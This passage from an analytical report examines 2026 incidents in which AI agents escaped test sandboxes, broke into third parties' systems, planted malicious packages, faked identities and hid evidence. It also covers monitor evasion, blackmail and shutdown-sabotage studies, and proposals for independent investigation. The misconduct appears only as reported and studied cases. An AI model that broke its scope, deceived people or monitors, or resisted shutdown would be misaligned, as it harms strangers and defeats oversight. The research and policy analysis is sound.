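Anthropic developed this argument furthest, in its account of its own three incidents. On 30 July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that surrounds a model in a test. The judgement depends on what the model believed. Guessing a weak password is appropriate in a capture-the-flag exercise, but it is a crime when the server belongs to someone who has not agreed to take part. If Claude reasonably believed that a real company's server was part of the exercise, the fault lies with the people who told Claude that the test machine was offline when they had left it connected to the internet.

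To support this, Anthropic listed four contrasts with the Hugging Face attack:

- It had found the incidents through its own review, and the affected organisations had not noticed them.
- Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out.
- The incidents were closer to set-up failures than alignment failures.
- Its most recent model had stopped on realising that the environment was real.

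The second contrast is the most substantial, because a model that breaks through a barrier has overridden something, while one that follows an open connection may not know that anyone meant to close it. But the difference ends once the model is outside, where the Claude models also broke into strangers' systems. The first contrast concerns the company's diligence and has no bearing on the models' inclinations. The company's review followed OpenAI's disclosure, and it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. The third contrast is the conclusion itself, so it cannot support it.

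Later work badly weakened the last contrast, which was the most encouraging. Anthropic reran the research model from the point in its transcript where it had backed off, and the model backed off again in only about 5 or 6 per cent of the replays. Anthropic now says the original decision to stop may have been luck.

Even in July, Anthropic attributed only part of the problem to the set-up. It acknowledged that all three models had behaved wrongly in some ways, and promised more training to address how far Mythos 5 had gone. It also said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although a partner had built the faulty environment.

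In September Anthropic withdrew its main judgement, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and it blamed the haste of an early disclosure. It now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore tell real systems from simulated ones, so its belief that it was in a simulation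 looks less like an innocent mistake than it did in July.

Anthropic kept much of its original case. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It considers the incidents more severe than anything it had reported in its system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment. It found that the models never went beyond their assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal evidence.

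These last assurances apply only to the four incidents in Irregular's environments. Anthropic said it was leaving the AISI case for later. But in AISI's test, Mythos 5 had already offered to collaborate with other agents and had disguised its earlier activity. A reader who took the September findings to describe Mythos 5 in general would therefore have had too favourable a view of it.

Meta has put more emphasis on the test set-up as the explanation. According to Kumari, the company has confirmed that Muse Spark altered a real website's database. In response, it promised independent checks that test environments are isolated, a review of scenarios before each evaluation, and no more references to real companies. Each of these measures would make a repeat less likely, but none would show whether the model had noticed that the website was real, or whether it would have acted differently if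 it had.

An incident can involve both a complete set-up failure and a complete alignment failure, because each explains a different part of it. The open connection gave the model the chance to attack a stranger, and the model's inclinations help to explain why it did. Anthropic ended up close to this position in September, when it wrote that Claude ought to behave appropriately even when the other layers of protection fail. The finding that a model had no goals of its own is limited comfort here, since all the harm in these incidents came from pursuing the goal that people had given it.

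### The argument in 2025

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, is more worried than Mitchell about the same incidents. He told Stokel-Walker that agents had repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not authorised when these looked useful. If models from several developers do this, he argued, the behaviour may be hard to get rid of and not a quirk of one company's training. A peculiar test environment explains the misbehaviour less well when different models misbehave in different environments, though the summer's incidents had a lot in common, above all the instruction to hack.

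Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo, had been in a similar dispute the year before. In May 2025 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, which included Apollo's advice not to release an early version of the model, even within the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Apollo had placed the model in high-stakes scenarios and given it strong goals. Anthropic replied mainly that this early version had been too ready to follow harmful instructions from whoever configured it, and that it believed later training had largely fixed the problem. The card also noted that the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice. This reply differs from the 2026 argument because Anthropic accepted the finding and disputed only whether it still applied. It is also easier to check, by running the same scenarios on the released version.

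The same card described a scenario in which Opus 4, playing an office assistant, learned from emails that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often blackmailed the engineer. Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic hardly disagreed, since it had deliberately left the model few options other than blackmail or accepting its replacement. When its researchers extended the work to 16 models from several developers that June, they again described the scenarios as artificial and said they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. Anthropic had designed the tests as well as Opus 4, so it was qualifying its own findings.

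Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to turn it off while it was working through maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They rewrote the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, and the sabotage disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer prompts of its own and found that they reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model.

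### What a fair appeal to context contains

Rajamanoharan and Nanda named a particular condition, explained why it might produce the behaviour, and removed it to see what would happen. A developer who wants to discount a finding because of the test conditions should do the same. It is not enough to say that the test differed from ordinary use, because every test does in some respect, and most of the differences don't affect the result.

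The claim about safeguards falls short at the second step, the explanation. The absence of a cyber classifier explains why nothing stopped Mythos 5 from sending malicious code to a stranger, but not why the model tried to send it or why it lied when someone objected. Anthropic says the models in Irregular's tests still had their safety training, which is supposed to work without a filter. The classifier replay therefore supports a claim about the product but doesn't bear on the claim about the model.

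The claim about missing instructions is plausible, and Anthropic has partly tested it. It replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the most recent input, and in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Better instructions would therefore have helped, perhaps a lot, but a sentence at the top of a prompt may lose its effect over a run of many hours. OpenAI offered no comparable test in its August statement.

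One way to test whether a model misbehaved because it believed it was in a simulation is to tell it that the environment is real. Anthropic found that strong hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge the possibility but hardly changed what it did. An unambiguous line identifying the host as live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. The belief therefore explains some of the behavior, but the model still treated its uncertainty as permission to continue.

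AISI's prompt for the broken task was faulty in only some of the runs, so AISI could roughly compare runs with and without the fault. Agents broke the rules in some of the runs without it too. AISI therefore had more support for saying that the fault did "not fully explain" what the agents did than either company had for its own claims that day.

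## The case for outside investigation, by agreement or by law

AISI could compare runs with and without the faulty prompt because it had built the test and had the logs. Anthropic could replay its models' transcripts because it had the transcripts and the models. Everyone else had to take the explanations on trust, including the July account that Anthropic largely withdrew in September. A developer can correct itself, as Anthropic did, but readers in July could not have known the account was wrong, and they might never have found out if Anthropic had not gone back to it.

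Advocates of outside investigation argue that a developer should not be the only judge of why its model misbehaved. They disagree about how outsiders should get access. METR works by agreement with the companies, while others want a public body that can demand evidence without the company's consent.

### Why the cause matters

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that responding to a sandbox escape only by building a better sandbox is a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations, they will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. On this view, someone also has to find out what the agents' motivations were and where those motivations came from.

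The choice of remedy also depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action does not prove misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason for it. A simple text filter might stop a confused model from repeating a forbidden command, but a model that was deliberately subverting its developer would get around the filter, so the developer would need a more robust and more expensive fix. The post calls the work of telling these cases apart "model forensics".

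*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes of an incident into three kinds. System-related causes lie in the model itself, such as dangerous material in its training data. Contextual causes lie in what the model encounters, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document. Cognitive causes are errors such as misunderstanding a request. Outsiders can learn about the context from a published prompt and something about the model's understanding from quoted reasoning. They cannot see the training for themselves, which may be one reason public argument about the 2026 incidents has focused so much on the test conditions.

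A developer can still share its findings before outside investigators have finished. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that a lab reach a preliminary conclusion quickly but not certify its own account as final, partly because the behaviour may be new and it is hard to tell whether it would recur elsewhere. The post calls for an independent evaluator with secure access to the evidence, enough expertise to challenge the lab's interpretation, and the authority to recommend safeguards.

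### METR's proposal

METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* describes in detail what such access might involve. Companies would log incidents, and independent researchers would lead or review deeper inquiries into the worst ones. METR published the piece on 28 July 2026, according to its *Updates*, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

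The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the questions METR wants answered. Those about the behaviour itself include which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and how the agent's reasoning changed. Investigators would also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A transcript alone cannot answer that last question because it records only what happened.

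METR's other questions concern the cause of the behaviour. Investigators would ask whether it appeared suddenly, and whether it might have been strengthened by particular rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the cause.

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Anthropic's replays of its research model show why this is useful, because an investigator with only the original transcript would have thought much better of that model.

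Under the proposal, investigators would also get complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves, so that they could reconstruct what happened. They would interview staff, who could explain decisions that no transcript covers, such as why OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

METR suggests that investigators run prompt-based classifiers, which are language models with written instructions to look for a certain kind of behaviour, over training records to estimate how often similar incidents had occurred. With this kind of access, outsiders could check OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded probing forbidden infrastructure, and whether other training runs had rewarded it too.

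METR would also welcome ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train a model on the rest and observe how its behaviour changes. These tests would give better evidence of cause than a search for suspicious examples, because a model can be trained on many examples of a behaviour without learning it. But the new training could be very expensive for a large model.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could first establish the basic facts. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, carried out an investigation of this narrower kind at OpenAI. OpenAI set the terms, and the investigation covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not how their training had produced the behaviour.

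### The 44 incidents

METR had evidence before July that such behaviour occurred at more than one company. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable internal models and much non-public information. According to The Decoder, the incidents included agents escaping from sandboxes, gaining permissions they were not supposed to have, inventing results, and trying to cover up what they had done.

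Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes two of the report's examples. An internal OpenAI model, told to use particular software for a task, ignored the instruction and inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole to technically complete its assignment, although its instructions prohibited cheating and workarounds. Neither case caused damage comparable to the break-in at Hugging Face, but concealment like the OpenAI model's makes a developer's own records less reliable.

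The count supports METR's claim that these were not isolated accidents. Readers can infer little from it about how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how thoroughly anyone checked the results. The count also depended on what the companies shared, and METR wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. Readers cannot use the count to rank the four developers either, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

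METR's overall judgement in May was fairly reassuring about the short term. It concluded that the agents of February and March could not have hidden a "rogue deployment" of significant scale (agents running without the company's knowledge or control) from an active investigation by the company. That conclusion is reassuring only if the company is investigating. The Decoder noted that in July at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the attack.

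There may also be too many known incidents for anyone to study each one in depth. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of cases in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails, according to an Axios report summarised in Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). This figure is not comparable with METR's 44, since many of the cases came from internal safety tests and most are not known to have caused tangible harm. But it complicates METR's proposal, because if only the worst incidents are investigated in depth, whoever chooses them has a lot of influence over what the public learns. The companies currently decide which incidents those are.

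### What negotiated access can achieve

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thought it very valuable for outsiders to arrive early. They worked on site at OpenAI while the company's own inquiry was still under way, and both sides' understanding changed as they went. The original plan was for two days at the end of July. In their first report to the company, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back to resolve these and run more experiments. They noted gaps in the data in their second report, so OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

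This back-and-forth is an advantage of working by agreement. The investigators did not know at the start what they would need, and they learned what to ask for by studying what they already had. A formal demand for documents might have produced the first set of data and then a dispute about whether the company owed them more. OpenAI also gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually generous access to its models for analysis. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

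The public got a better account as a result. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Much of what outsiders know about why agents joined the attack and how they pressured each other comes from passages Wijk and colleagues quoted or paraphrased. Even Cotra, who had studied such systems for years, told Axios she was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer.

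Outside investigators with negotiated access have also found weaknesses before they led to a public incident. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally. In March METR had published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. Both companies let the investigators say publicly that they had found weaknesses.

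But the researchers need developers to keep inviting them. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware throughout that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter without it.

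The terms can also be much more restrictive than those at OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had begun before Anthropic announced its programme of embedded evaluators, so they expected different terms for later work.

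### The case for legal powers

Critics of the voluntary approach object less to the investigators' conduct than to their dependence on the developer's consent. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body with expert staff, the resources to examine the systems involved, and the authority to compel documents and testimony. It could also work with outside specialists such as METR. Legal powers would therefore not have to replace the existing investigators, and might strengthen their position when they make requests of developers.

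Arnold and Llerena take the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, as their model. They concede that the Hugging Face breach was less severe than a plane crash, but consider it serious and costly, and unlikely to be the last or the worst. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes an independent federal agency that must investigate every civil aviation accident, determine its probable cause and recommend ways to prevent another, so an airline cannot decide whether its accident is investigated.

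Under the statute reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*, the NTSB can hold hearings, administer oaths, and subpoena witnesses and evidence. The statute also provides for special boards of inquiry, whose public members must have relevant training and experience and no financial interest in an aviation business involved in the accident. A similar ban on financial interests in AI investigations would probably exclude some of the people who now know the most about the models, so the government might need to pay to train or hire others.

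The comparison has limits. If companies are finding incidents by the tens of thousands, Congress could hardly require an inquiry into every one, so the law would need a threshold of severity and someone to decide which cases met it. The evidence is different too. Investigators can take the wreckage of an aircraft to a hangar, but a large AI model normally runs on its developer's computers, and the people who best understand its training work for the developer. A subpoena can produce records and witnesses, but to run the experiments METR describes, investigators would also need the computers and a good deal of technical help.

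Even the NTSB depends on the companies it investigates. In 1996 it invited Boeing to help investigate the crash of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, and relied on the company's expertise. It later emerged that Boeing had withheld a study of flammable vapour in the centre fuel tank of the aircraft's military versions. The power to demand a document is of limited use to investigators who don't know it exists. Legal powers would still have given OpenAI's investigators some recourse if the company had refused to fill the gaps they noticed.

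The attack led to calls for different kinds of government action. MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, describes a coalition letter that asked the administration to open an independent inquiry supported by outside auditors. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* called on Congress to investigate. According to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Representative Lieu's office, six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. A routine audit might find a weak sandbox before an agent does, but it would not explain why a particular agent had attacked someone.

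There is also a case for rules that apply before a model's release. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that the greatest near-term risks may come from models that companies use internally, often for months before releasing them. It adds that no federal framework requires independent assessment of those risks. The Hugging Face attack fits that argument.

Without such powers, officials have mostly had to ask for information. A letter of 9 September, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorised activities. It also asked whether the company had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. At a Senate hearing three weeks later, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed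 AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Mother Jones reported that in January 2025 the Trump administration had cut one of the government's own sources of such facts, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats.

Support for investigation by agreement overlaps with support for legislation. Cotra worked on OpenAI's premises at its invitation, and she told Axios that the industry needed rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly" to get out of its difficulties.

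### The developers' objections

In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to criticism of the company's terms partly by pointing out that it had invited the researchers into its offices. The researchers were grateful for this, but it doesn't address Arnold and Llerena's complaint that they needed an invitation.

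Developers have stronger reasons for limiting access, including the need to keep their training methods secret. Competitors may be able to learn something about how a model was built from its reasoning and the length of its runs. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues publish only thirty verbatim pieces of reasoning, although their private report to the company contained over a hundred. They paraphrased some of the others and labelled the paraphrases. This seems a workable compromise for transcripts, because the investigators could read the originals and the public could still follow the argument. It would be harder to do this with training data, since a paraphrase might leave out the detail that explains the behaviour.

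Outsiders who hold such secrets also have to protect them. In 2026, despite METR's confidentiality controls, attackers stole a key it used to access public models, and later that year they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A federal agency holding several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target, so the objection applies to compelled access at least as much as to voluntary access.

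Transcripts of a successful attack can contain stolen passwords, private data and working instructions for repeating the attack, so Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims by not publishing most of its transcripts. Protecting the victims is a much weaker reason to withhold the transcripts from an investigator bound to confidentiality, particularly if the victims want to know what happened.

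Investigations burden staff during a live incident, because the people who can answer an investigator's questions are also trying to shut out the attackers. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's employees had helped them during an unusually busy period. METR's suggestion of a short inquiry followed by a longer one would relieve some of this pressure, provided that the evidence is kept until the longer one begins, unlike the early messages that OpenAI erased when it replaced its package store. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. If staff had a duty to preserve records, it would take up far less of their time than a duty to explain everything at once.

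A further objection is that testers will lose access if every finding becomes a scandal, a concern that influenced the investigators' own report. A law that applied to every developer would partly solve this, because a company could no longer avoid embarrassment by not inviting investigators. But the law might also give companies less reason to search for incidents, if finding one brings only an inquiry and bad headlines. Anthropic discovered its first three incidents by searching its own records, and no investigator could have demanded the records of an incident that nobody had noticed. A law on investigations might therefore also have to require companies to search.

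The developers and their critics still disagree on four questions. The first is whether a test with the safeguards removed shows anything about models in ordinary use, which affects how much there is to investigate. The second is whether anyone should trust an investigation when the company being investigated sets its terms. The other two are whether companies have enough reason to disclose incidents unprompted and how much the law already requires them to report.

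## Whether permissive tests say anything about deployed models

Customers of a released model generally get the same trained network that outside testers used, with filters and other safeguards around it. Whether a permissive test's result applies to them depends on how much of the behaviour came from the network and how much from the test's surroundings. The best evidence on this is the set of replays Anthropic published in September. Anthropic ran them on its own models and relied heavily on language models to grade the outputs. It is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single rate.

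### Removed classifiers

A missing cyber classifier explains why an attack wasn't blocked, but not why the model attempted it. The inclination to attack depends partly on training, and customers get the same trained model whatever filters they have. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The company released the other version because its employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the impossible tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this copy had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the finished Mythos 5 that customers use.

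A customer's protection also depends on the safeguard. Besides its cyber classifiers, Anthropic tested auto mode, a filter in its programming tool Claude Code that checks each action before the model takes it. Auto mode would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the filter's instructions allowed.

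Agents that a developer uses internally may have no cyber classifier. Anthropic checks nearly all of its internal agents' work with monitors that read transcripts afterwards. It found that the monitor it tested would have flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions Mythos 5 took when uploading the malicious package. The monitor is a language model, and it classified the activity as allowed because Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions. Anthropic has since built monitors that can halt a run in progress, and reports that these catch such behaviour reliably.

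### Missing limits

AISI published the exact prompt it gave its agents. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from it that the models had not broken any rules but had found loopholes, like a genie granting a badly worded wish. A reader's comment under his post quotes the prompt's instruction not to give up if the first approach failed and to try other methods and tools, so the agents had some encouragement to look for unusual routes.

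Schneier's reading is reasonable for actions such as registering an account with an outside service, but less so for the invented personas. If a model needs to be told not to deceive strangers, that is at least as worrying in ordinary use as in a test, because few customers write down everything their assistant must not do. AISI's prompt at least named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope.

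Anthropic measured how much an explicit limit helps by replaying Opus 4.7's attack on the real company whose name matched its fictional target. In unmodified replays, the model acted against the company's site about 69 per cent of the time, counting everything from browsing its pages to trying to get past its login. Adding a domain record showing that the business was several years old left the rate at about 67 per cent, as one would expect, since the model had already accepted that the company was real. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of that activity was read-only. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

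Opus 4.7 therefore mostly obeyed limits when someone stated them, but it hardly ever checked whether there were any. Ownership or permission came up as a question in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, and whether this covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. It could evidently work this out when questioned. Anthropic can fairly say that a clear prompt would probably have prevented this attack, but a customer who forgets to write one can't rely on the model's judgement.

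Mythos 5 obeyed less consistently. Anthropic's reminder about scope lost much of its effect after one more turn, stopping the model in only 55 per cent of replays.

### What the model believed

A transcript records what a model wrote about its situation, which may not be why it acted. In AISI's worst case, even the written reasoning was inconsistent about what was real. According to iTnews, the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but apparently took the project's developers for part of the exercise.

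Anthropic saw a similar division when it built a simulated hacking task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In 76 per cent of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while writing that both the computers and the people were real. The model may have doubted whichever part of the situation would have given it a reason to stop.

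Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5's stated belief followed the evidence. Researchers paused the transcript of the package attack at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. This share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250, out of roughly 1,880, and was close to zero by the time the package went online. During this time the model was collecting evidence that the internet was real. The share later jumped to about 40 per cent, just after the software condensed the model's long record into a summary so that it could continue, but it had fallen after an earlier summary. The evidence alone seems unlikely to have caused these swings.

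The answers also depended on the audience. When researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. When the model admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56 per cent of these cases it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7 per cent it stopped or scaled back.

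None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The researchers also tried to read the model's beliefs with a tool that translates its internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model had described the environment as simulated, the tool's output contained signs that the model believed it was real. But the tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak.

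A better test is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent either way. The explicit statement that the host was live did stop the original upload, though in 22 per cent of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

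The research model's behaviour depended much more on what it believed. It backed off in every replay when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and in none when the inserted statement said that the internet was simulated. False belief therefore explains the research model's attack much better than it explains Mythos 5's. The research model had still reached its belief by reasoning badly. In its original reasoning, it treated 31 per cent of the evidence it gathered as signs of a real system, while a separate copy, shown the same evidence piece by piece, did so for 66 per cent.

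#### Evaluation awareness can distort a test in either direction

A developer who attributes misbehaviour to a model's false belief that the situation was not real implies that the model would behave better if it knew the truth. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* found the opposite pattern. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted in a blackmail scenario. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1 per cent of runs when it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign the belief, so whatever made the scenario seem real in some runs may also have affected what the model did.

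These results are compatible. A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, but it may also be more willing to harm people if it thinks they are fictional. A hacking exercise could produce both effects, and nobody can say whether the test overstates or understates the danger without knowing which effect is stronger.

Models could often recognise tests by 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. An agent that can explore its surroundings has more evidence than a model that only reads transcripts. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified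 the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures.

### Broken tasks

Models seem more likely to use forbidden methods when they have no permitted ones. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to quit, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working, and it tried seven more times during the run. It eventually broke into a stranger's system and read one person's personal information.

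Anthropic's research model had kept working after its target shut down automatically partway through a run. To test whether permission to stop would have changed this, researchers replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding that the target was gone. This supports the developers' explanation, since the model apparently carried on partly because it had no approved way to stop.

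AISI's faulty prompt can't explain all the misbehaviour in its tests. According to the comment under Schneier's post, some agents working on the harder of the two cyber ranges had received the instructions for the other one, which made the task look unsolvable. But AISI reported that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The task was still hard in those runs, so those results don't show how the agents would behave on an easy one.

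A task that can't be completed honestly is not enough by itself to make a model misbehave, either. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with no honest way to complete the task and notes from other agents explaining how to break in. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in how tasks are graded. That version attacked in 38 per cent of runs. Since the models faced the same kind of task, training probably explains the difference.

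Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. Files go missing, passwords expire, and people ask for things their permissions don't allow. A developer can't treat impossible tasks as unique to tests unless customers rarely encounter them.

### AISI's counts, worked through

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (20.9 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (2.9 per cent). If every run had been independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be roughly 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.5 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. On the same assumption, two models with the same underlying rate would produce a gap at least this large only about 2 per cent of the time.

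But the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used what earlier ones had left on GitHub. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have stayed within bounds without those materials. The rate would be 3 in 43, or 7 per cent, with an interval of about 2 to 19 per cent, and the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run also involved material left by another agent. Without it, the count might have been 0 in 35, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent.

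The rates also average over different conditions. AISI used two ranges of different difficulty, and only some of the prompts were faulty. A model that happened to get more runs on the harder range or with faulty prompts would look worse for that reason alone.

AISI uses a broader measure of misconduct in its cyber tests, counting any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. That figure is not comparable with 1 in 35, because it can include actions that never affect an outsider, but it shows that such behaviour was not confined to one badly prepared challenge.

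Even an exact rate from AISI's test would not be a rate for ordinary use. The frequency of harm among customers is roughly a product of three quantities:

harm per task ≈ P(provoking conditions) × P(model acts, given those conditions) × P(safeguards fail, given that it acts)

A permissive test mainly helps estimate how often a model acts badly once the conditions for it arise. Suppose that one customer task in 10,000 creates conditions like those in the test, that the model then acts badly 20 per cent of the time, and that the safeguards miss one attempt in ten. Harm would occur in two tasks per million. An individual customer would probably never see it, but there would be about 200 cases in 100 million tasks.

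Only the 20 per cent in this example resembles anything AISI measured, and the other two numbers are invented. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions that led its models to misbehave arise in deployment. A developer that wants to reassure the public could publish an estimate of this frequency. For agents working inside the company without classifiers or live monitoring, the chance that safeguards fail could be close to 100 per cent.

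### Evidence nearer to ordinary use

Anthropic also tested its models on ordinary programming work without telling them to hack. The tasks involved software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, and running computer systems. The model could not complete them without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The table compares the share of runs in which each model attempted this with the share in which it did severe harm in the simulated hacking task.

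| Model | Severe harm in the hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

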